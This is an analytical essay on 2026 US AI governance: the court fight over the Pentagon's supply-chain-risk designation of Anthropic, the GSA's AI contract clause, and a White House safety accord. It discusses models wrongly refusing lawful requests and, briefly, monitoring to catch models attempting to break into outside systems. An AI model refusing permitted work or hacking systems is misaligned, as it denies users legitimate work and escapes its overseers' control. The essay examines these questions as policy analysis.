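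Anthropic argued that "manipulate" has to imply bad intent because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. The majority disagreed. An article in the National Law Review explains that the word appears twice in the definition, once for what a person does to a product and once for the effect on its use, and that the judges did not think it always implied bad intent. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's reasons for what it did to the product did not matter. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", and as calling the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

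The majority could disagree with Lin about the outcome without rejecting her reading of § 3252, because the words "adversary" and "subvert" in that statute suggest hostility much more clearly than "any person" and "manipulate" in the statute the majority applied.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable because checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain. It held that, given the urgency, Anthropic could properly be heard after the decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. The majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection with Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety.

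The dates partly support the majority on this last point. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, and said he would carry it out if Anthropic did not accept the contract term. But the dispute was already in the news by then, and Hegseth's post is good evidence that he resented the criticism. He probably had both motives. Lin asked whether the government had shown that it would have done the same without the speech. It is hard to see how it could have shown this for the ban on all commercial activity, which went far beyond what the contract dispute required.

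### What Claude could refuse

The two courts also describe the product differently. Lin treated the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as purely contractual. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means in the military's version of Claude. That version had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

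Katsas, by contrast, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A military system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery but could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon would then have to catch the change in testing or discover it in use.

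The majority gave rather thin evidence that this had already gone wrong. It said that restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The incident that the government repeatedly raised before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

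The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a recent overseas operation. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use when talking to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

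The two incidents show why a commander might want more certainty about what Claude will do, though neither suggests sabotage. On the majority's reading of § 4713, that concern was enough to support the designation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. When a statute lists specific acts and ends with "or otherwise", courts often read the final phrase as covering only acts of the same kind. This statute's list includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so she would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

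The wording partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But a supplier who innocently adds an unwanted function has also manipulated the product in the majority's sense. If that is enough for a designation, "maliciously" excludes nobody, and Congress had no reason to include it. Henderson's reading seems better because it avoids this problem.

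Henderson also warned that a contractor that applied lawful restrictions in good faith would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

### Buying elsewhere, excluding a product and binding contractors

The government's public statements conflated three powers: choosing another supplier, excluding a product from its own systems, and banning contractors from using it. A ban on contractors can cover only their government work or all of their work, and the law treats these very differently.

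| Power | What it would mean for Claude | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The Pentagon lets its contract end and buys a rival's model | Nobody disputes it |
| Excluding a product from its own systems | The Pentagon removes Claude from its networks | Upheld under § 4713 |
| Stopping contractors from using it on defence work | A company may not use Claude to build software for the Pentagon | Upheld under § 4713 |
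| Stopping contractors from using it at all | The same company may not use Claude for its civilian customers | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allows it |

In his order, the president tried to exclude a supplier from the whole government at once. Lin blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not put it back into effect.

Anthropic did not object to the Pentagon choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. The department could therefore probably have removed Claude from most of its own systems without a designation, and it needed one mainly to control its contractors.

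There is a good argument for that control. If a contractor builds Claude into a command system, the Pentagon depends on a model it did not choose, and a refusal at the wrong moment is as dangerous as if it had bought the model directly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

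Michael was blunter on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in his supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description fits Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers better than the two restrictions it had insisted on keeping for the military. A contractor that buys Claude commercially could well be subject to those stricter rules, so Michael had identified a real problem. But Anthropic could have solved it by extending the military's terms to contractors, and a company that won't sell for some purpose is usually just the wrong supplier for that purpose.

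In practice, the ban on contractors may reach further than the law requires. It applies through a standard clause in federal contracts that prohibits using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A firm might use Claude in its accounting software, or through another company's tool that all its employees share. The National Law Review article says it is unclear whether such uses count, and that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. That would produce part of the wider boycott that the government admits it cannot order.

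### What the ruling means for trained safeguards

Developers train nearly every leading model to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition of manipulation covers much more than Anthropic's two restrictions. Katsas's examples included the training that stops Claude from helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Safety frameworks call for this kind of protection, so under the majority's reading of § 4713, a developer that follows its framework is manipulating its product.

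A secretary cannot ban a model on that ground alone. He must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. But the court was willing to accept a complete break during a war without requiring closer review of each use, so these conditions may not restrain a determined secretary much.

The majority's definition would cover OpenAI's technical safeguards as easily as Anthropic's. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement relies heavily on those safeguards. If they refused a lawful request in a crisis, a secretary could make much the same finding against OpenAI, although the agreement might make that less likely.

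A cautious supplier might therefore write its limits into the contract but not train them into the model. That would be bad for safety, because contractual limits are hard to check on a classified network. It also might not protect the supplier, since Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to train contract terms into its model.

The ruling could also affect suppliers that have nothing to do with AI. A software company that can cut off a customer over unpaid bills can deny the government a function. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

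The Pentagon's strongest answer is that trained behaviour is unusually hard to predict. An engineer can look up an engine's temperature limit, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters exactly when it will refuse. Testing can also miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one in 10,000 requests of some kind, a test with 1,000 such requests has about a 90% chance of finding no refusals (0.9999 to the power of 1,000), and testers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

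But every supplier's model is unpredictable. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If unpredictability is the problem, the obvious remedy is to test all models more strictly and to build systems that can keep working when a model refuses a request.

### Whether the threat deters safeguards

Seventeen former officials argue that the designation deters companies from building safeguards, which is plausible given the financial incentives. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its $200 million Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's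 model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Those figures include the commercial boycott, which Lin struck down, so the remaining threat is smaller. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion. A small company that earns most of its money from defence work would be in a much weaker position, and would probably give up a safeguard before a secretary had to threaten it publicly.

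The government replies that this was a dispute about one contract. On 18 November it told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek. The majority's account of the facts supports this position. In that account, the Pentagon worked with Anthropic through years of public campaigning for AI safety, and acted only when the company refused a term that the Pentagon considered essential. On that view, a supplier can still build and negotiate safeguards, and is at risk only if it keeps refusing a term after the Pentagon has made its final decision.

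That is somewhat reassuring, but a safeguard matters most when the customer wants it removed. The government's argument about the contract also does not narrow the definition of "manipulate", so a later secretary could use that definition against a supplier over a much less serious disagreement.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. The conflict with Lin's ruling is the weakest ground because the two courts applied different statutes, though their findings on free speech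 are hard to reconcile.

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The dangers described there are a reason for the government to want a say over such systems, but they are also Anthropic's reason for building in limits.

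Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer call petitions for a full-court rehearing a long shot but think this one has better prospects than usual, because the issue is new and important and one judge dissented. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from. The court does not appear to have decided on the petition by late November.

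Lin's judgment may not be final either. The government had appealed her March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

If Anthropic wins its rehearing, the Pentagon will still be free to buy from Anthropic's rivals. The main practical change would be that defence contractors could again use Claude in their Pentagon work, unless a particular contract ruled it out.

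## The contract clause for US civilian agencies

The GSA proposed a similar "any lawful use" term for civilian agencies in the same week that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It later dropped much of the proposal, and a narrower clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

The GSA negotiates contracts that other public bodies can order from. Its Multiple Award Schedule works like a catalogue, with terms agreed in advance. In August 2025, the GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule, making them available to state and local governments as well as federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), expected the AI clause to cover the GSA's other governmentwide contracts.

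A supplier that rejects a standard Schedule term can therefore lose access to many buyers at once. Under the original plan, Schedule suppliers would have had 60 days to accept the clause or leave, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). The GSA can use Schedule terms to influence much of the market without a vote in Congress.

### The draft of 6 March

The first draft of clause 552.239-7001, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that provided the AI.

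The GSA added that nobody would have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The ban therefore targeted filters, standing instructions and usage rules, while refusals trained into the model could apparently stay. Suppliers found this hard to interpret. The Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, asked in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* whether developers would have to train future models without guardrails or agencies would stop buying models that had them.

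There is a reasonable case for the GSA's approach. Civilian officials do lawful work that can trigger a filter built for the general public. An epidemiologist may ask about dangerous pathogens, and a customs officer about ways to hide drugs. It would be wasteful for every agency to negotiate such exceptions with every supplier.

The US Chamber of Commerce supported that aim but not the wording. Richards (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, warned that agencies could use a system for work it was never designed or tested to do and leave the supplier facing the liability. Baker Botts also saw a conflict between the wording and the draft's requirement for truthful answers, since developers make models refuse some questions to avoid giving unreliable answers.

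The clause took precedence over any conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy. However, an agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence paragraph for a particular order, so an agency could still accept a supplier's limits.

Suppliers already had little power to enforce those limits by cutting off service. The July edition of the GSA's general terms, which Koses (2026) issued in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, forbids suppliers of commercial products from suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken its terms must bring a claim and keep working in the meantime.

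Contractors would also have been responsible for every company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI they used. They would have been allowed to use only American systems, with no components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Baker Botts doubted that anyone could apply this rule to an ordinary system, which might combine a US company's model with training data labelled in Kenya, open-source components from several countries and chips made in Taiwan.

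The ban went further than White House policy, which was to "maximize" the use of American AI, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

### What the GSA changed

Suppliers had 14 days to comment on the March draft. The GSA published a rewritten version on 17 June, took comments until 3 August and held a public listening session. It issued the final clause on 28 September.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
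|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which it did not define | A language model processes government data, unless its role is incidental or it is built into a common product such as a word processor | A language model is a "material feature" of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | Apparently as in June |
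| Supplier's commercial terms | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all AI providers | Contractor passes on specific duties to four types of company | Contractor passes on duties to subcontractors that handle government data, but remains responsible |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractor must maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they create no security or control risk | Similar preference; contractor need not pass foreign-control duties on to fully open models |
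| Political content | Neutral, without "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion | Neutral, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing a system after the contractor breaks the rules | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

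GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence in its June rewrite. The government may use the model only for the work described in the contract or order, and only with the commercially available features it needs for that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the change (PSC, 2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the changes in the final clause without mentioning the broader licence returning, so the June limit probably still applies.

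It is less clear what happened to the ban on refusals, which Crowell & Moring do not discuss in their comparison of the two drafts. Even if the ban remains, the narrower licence would weaken it, because a supplier whose commercial model refuses certain requests can argue that the refusals are part of the product the agency bought.

The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) confirms. But the scope of each order now matters more than the GSA's standard wording. An agency could try to write "any lawful purpose" into an order, and a supplier that objected could decline to bid for that order and still sell to other agencies.

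Civil society groups had focused on the "unbiased AI principles", the rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, and won most of what they wanted. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. But agencies may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. A vague test could let officials penalise a supplier for answers they dislike.

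The GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own regulations that it can use immediately. The clause applies to new solicitations, and officials may add it to existing contracts. The GSA will add it to Schedule contracts through mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The agency still plans a formal rule, with another round of public comment, so the text could change again.

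### A document tool for Veterans Affairs

Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The company rents its AI model from a developer under a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. Suppose, to add some invented details, that VA doctors use the tool to summarise patients' records and the order is worth $400,000.

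Under the March draft, the company would have promised the VA that the tool would not refuse work because of the developer's policies, but the developer would have made no promise to the VA. If a veteran's psychiatric notes described self-harm and the developer's filter blocked such descriptions, the tool might return an error. The company would then have broken its promise because of a filter it could not switch off.

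The company has a better chance of meeting the final clause's requirements. The clause would cover this tool, since the GSA expressly included AI document products. The company must use reasonable efforts to keep the model accurate and "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also tell the VA within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or performance.

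If the developer handles the VA's records as a subcontractor, the company must also get the developer to accept the relevant duties. A large developer might refuse, because losing a 200-person customer would cost it very little. The company could instead run the model on a system where the developer never sees the records, so that most of those duties should not apply to the developer.

Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy, since a developer that never receives the records can hardly leak them. It works less well for safety, because a fault introduced in training affects patients wherever the model runs.

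The VA can test the tool with its own automated benchmarks and suspend its use at any time. But its tests would mostly cover outputs, and the developer knows far more about how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. The company has neither the VA's power nor the developer's knowledge. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor may depend on its provider to learn about system changes and security incidents. If the developer updated the model without announcing it, the company might not know there was anything to report until a doctor complained.

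Suppose an update makes the tool omit some drug allergies from its summaries, and a patient dies after receiving penicillin. If the VA ended the order because the company had broken the contract, the company could owe up to $100,000 towards the cost of removing the tool.

The company could owe much more under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly bill the government falsely. Damages can be three times the government's loss, which would be $1.2 million if the whole order was worthless, plus a penalty for each false invoice. A company that honestly did not know about the fault would have a good defence, but one that ignored obvious warnings might not. Whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves, and Baker Botts expects them to sue "the company holding the contract — not the one controlling the technology".

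The patient's family could claim against the government if VA staff had been negligent, for example by relying on the summary without checking the record. They could also sue the company, and perhaps the developer, under state law. The company might try to recover its losses from the developer, but click-through agreements commonly limit what a developer owes. A clause in the company's agreement requiring the VA to cover those losses would usually be unenforceable under the GSA's general terms.

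The developer could therefore pay less than the small company that rented its model, even though the developer caused the fault. A larger contractor could negotiate a better agreement or buy more insurance, so this arrangement may also push small firms out of the market.

### What the agency must do itself

The VA has its own duties under three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

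**M-25-21**, issued in April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For each such use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, if necessary by sending it queries and studying the answers
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible harm
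- monitor the system and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for affected people to appeal

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, in writing, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary.

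The document tool might not count as high-impact. The VA could say that the doctor makes the decision and the summary is only an aid. That is formally true, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may read only the summary. If the VA classified the tool as an aid, the company could not force the VA to carry out the tests.

M-25-22, issued on the same day, governs purchases. It tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier and bars contractors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It does not cover AI built into common commercial products, such as word processors, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally. The Chamber of Commerce asked the GSA to copy both exclusions, and the June draft largely did so.

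Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to obtain documents about each model, including the supplier's acceptable use policy. The law firm Baker Botts notes that OMB called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which could help someone bring a False Claims Act case. The firm also cites a Supreme Court ruling that calling a requirement material does not by itself settle whether it is.

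The GSA's clause helps agencies with some of this work. The supplier must provide commercially reasonable means of human oversight and, for systems that work in several steps, a summary of the steps recorded. The summary would show a VA official which documents the tool searched, but not why it left out an allergy.

The evidence on compliance is mostly indirect and not encouraging. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the lists of AI uses that agencies had to publish under earlier rules. An agency has to know which AI systems it has before it can test them all. Of the 20 agencies that reported any uses, only five gave complete information about all of them.

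The VA's inspector general warned in January 2026 that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the patient safety risks of generative AI chat tools. This suggests that a contractor should not count on the VA to catch a dangerous summary. The warning does not show that the VA broke the M-25-21 requirements, because agencies had until April to apply them.

### Whether a supplier can blame the buyer

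It seems unfair to make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a design the government ordered. US law recognises this in the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

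By five votes to four, the court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The majority reasoned that the government has to weigh safety against military performance, and that contractors would charge the government more to cover the cost of lawsuits.

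The defence would probably not help the company with the missing allergies. The VA ordered an accurate summary, so the company could have met both the contract and its ordinary duty of care. The court gave the similar example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can still be liable for omitting a safety feature.

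A supplier has a better case when the buyer's override causes the harm. Suppose the developer's policy forbids recommending drug doses for individual patients, and its filter blocks such requests. The VA insists on getting the tool without the filter, the model recommends ten times the right dose, and a patient dies. The harm followed from the VA's decision to do without that specific safeguard.

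Even then, a general licence such as the one in the March draft would be poor evidence of that choice. "Any lawful Government purpose" permits uses of the product but doesn't specify how to build it. The ban on refusals was more specific, but the GSA wrote it for every AI contract, so a court might doubt that anyone had considered the danger of removing this filter for this use. A supplier would be in a stronger position if the VA had read the supplier's warning and then ordered the change in writing.

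The duty to warn should encourage suppliers to be candid. A company that knew from its tests that the model got one dose in 200 wrong would have to tell the VA or risk losing the defence. But the company in the example may not know the error rate, because the developer has the test results, and the developer may not know that the VA removed the filter.

The defence could fail even with a written order and a clear warning, because *Boyle* concerned military equipment and lower courts disagree about whether the defence covers civilian products. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, refused in 1990 to extend it to paint that the Army Corps of Engineers bought for a civilian project. The Third Circuit allowed it in 1993 for the maker of an ambulance built under a GSA contract, so the company's protection might depend on where the patient lived.

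The court also distinguished products made to government specifications from stock items. If an official orders a standard helicopter by model number, the court said, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. Most AI tools on the Schedule are stock items, and the GSA's final clause moved closer to ordinary commercial terms, as suppliers wanted. The change probably protects suppliers' safeguards better than the March draft would have, but a supplier that sells the VA its normal product can hardly claim that the VA designed it.

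A supplier could ask the government to promise to cover its losses. Crowell & Moring suggested considering this under Public Law 85-804, which allows such promises for unusually hazardous risks. A tool that summarises medical records would probably not qualify, even though a mistake in one summary can kill a patient.

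## The White House accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026, the day after the GSA issued its final clause, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page agreement on safety. A procurement clause binds only companies that want the government's business. The accord covers all the frontier models the six companies train and deploy, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

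The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use it. Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, where he is president, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The other signatories were Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

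Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 voluntary commitments, which covered fifteen companies by that September.

### What each layer requires

Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The first three columns of this table follow the wording reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and the last column gives the dates that officials and the companies agreed on in December.

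| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems | How dangerous a model may become before the company must hold it back | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
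| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | "Partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, what they test and who reads the report | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What the directors must do about a serious problem, and how soon | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

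No federal agency supervises compliance with the accord, and there is no penalty for breaking it, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The companies need not publish their audits, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results. The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves each company to set its own limits and choose who checks its work. The accord does not specify who is liable if someone is hurt.

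Trump called the accord "morally binding". Ignoring it could also carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. The FTC could easily pursue a company that advertised an audit it had never had, but a company that hired a lenient auditor would have kept its promise.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and agreed on the deadlines in the table, according to CNA (2026). Semafor still called the accord nonbinding but thought the meeting "adds heft" to it, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, since anyone can now ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor.

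Oddly, the auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. If a board committee meets on 31 January, the standards may have taken effect only that day, so the directors will mostly be reviewing plans. The White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum for each, though "internal" suggests the second.

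The officials came from the administration's AI task force, probably the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

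The Force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy, not to police the companies. Anthropic may also doubt the Force's neutrality, since Michael negotiated against the company for the Pentagon and was still calling it a supply chain risk in November.

### Whether the accord raises the baseline

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. His view has some merit, since all six companies now have the same written duties, and a signatory that had no outside auditor or safety committee has promised to get one. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the accord also makes no exception for when rivals are careless.

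But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a careful company builds monitoring meant to catch 95% of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and it catches 90%. A laxer company aims for 50% and catches 55%. An auditor who follows the wording would fault the careful company and pass the lax one, although the lax company misses 45 attempts in 100 and the careful one only 10. A company that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to set low targets.

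A common standard would remove this problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not specify a single testing method or a common auditor appointed by the government. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, but if they all have to agree, the least willing company could keep the standard low. The meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

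The auditor's independence is another weak point, since each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms have to register with an oversight board that inspects their work. An AI company can hire anyone it calls independent. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could eventually help.

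### What the companies had already promised

The first two layers add little for developers with detailed safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already test their models for most of the dangers listed in the accord, and many developers have internal safety teams. OpenAI's framework also provides for a board committee to oversee safety decisions.

Outside review is the more substantial addition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already provides for a regular outside check of procedures, but it requires outside review of a risk report only in some cases. The accord requires outside review without such conditions, and its auditor must check whether the controls work as well as whether staff followed the steps. Anthropic has separately agreed to accept embedded outside evaluators. A committee of independent directors may also be new for Google, whose framework refers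 only to an "appropriate governance function".

In other respects the accord is much weaker than the frameworks. It has no capability thresholds, and none of the four layers requires a company to delay a model. OpenAI's framework can require the company to halt a model's development, and most of the six companies promised at Seoul in 2024 not to deploy a model that exceeded their own risk thresholds. Under the accord, if an auditor found a serious fault, the company would have to fix it but could release the model first.

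The accord leaves the older promises in place, because its four layers are in addition to any other precautions. It probably raises the minimum standard for how companies organise their safety work, mostly at the signatories that had done least, but it does not raise the minimum standard for how safe a model must be.

### Government review before release

The administration already had a voluntary scheme for the government, rather than a hired auditor, to review models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order suggesting that developers share their latest models with the federal government for a 30-day review before public release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that even this order met notable opposition inside the administration, and that Trump signed it privately and without notice.

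The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would most likely do the testing. It leads the evaluations under a separate agreement in which Google, Microsoft and xAI share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft has agreed to federal testing even though it did not sign the accord.

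The scheme is voluntary, and there is no known penalty for refusing a review. A developer might still hesitate to annoy a government that is also a large customer, particularly after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. If the testers find something alarming, the developer presumably still decides whether to release the model.

It is unclear which models have gone through the June review, so customers can't assume that the government has examined a model just because the scheme exists. Participation in a voluntary scheme can also fall without anyone outside noticing.

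The testers' capacity may also be a limit. If six developers each released a major model every two months and each review took 30 days, testers would be reviewing about three models at any time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and developers directly.

OpenAI wanted to go further than the order. The day after Trump signed it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Congress promoting a proposal that included mandatory review of models. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that the proposal's obligations have to be met in sequence, because requirements such as third-party audits depend on steps that OpenAI did not state. The accord has a similar problem, because it calls for audits before anyone has agreed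 what an auditor should test.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made federal access to new models compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have to:

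- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report any safety or security incident within 30 days, or 72 hours when it puts national security in imminent danger

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. One objection shows little about how the whole Senate would have voted.

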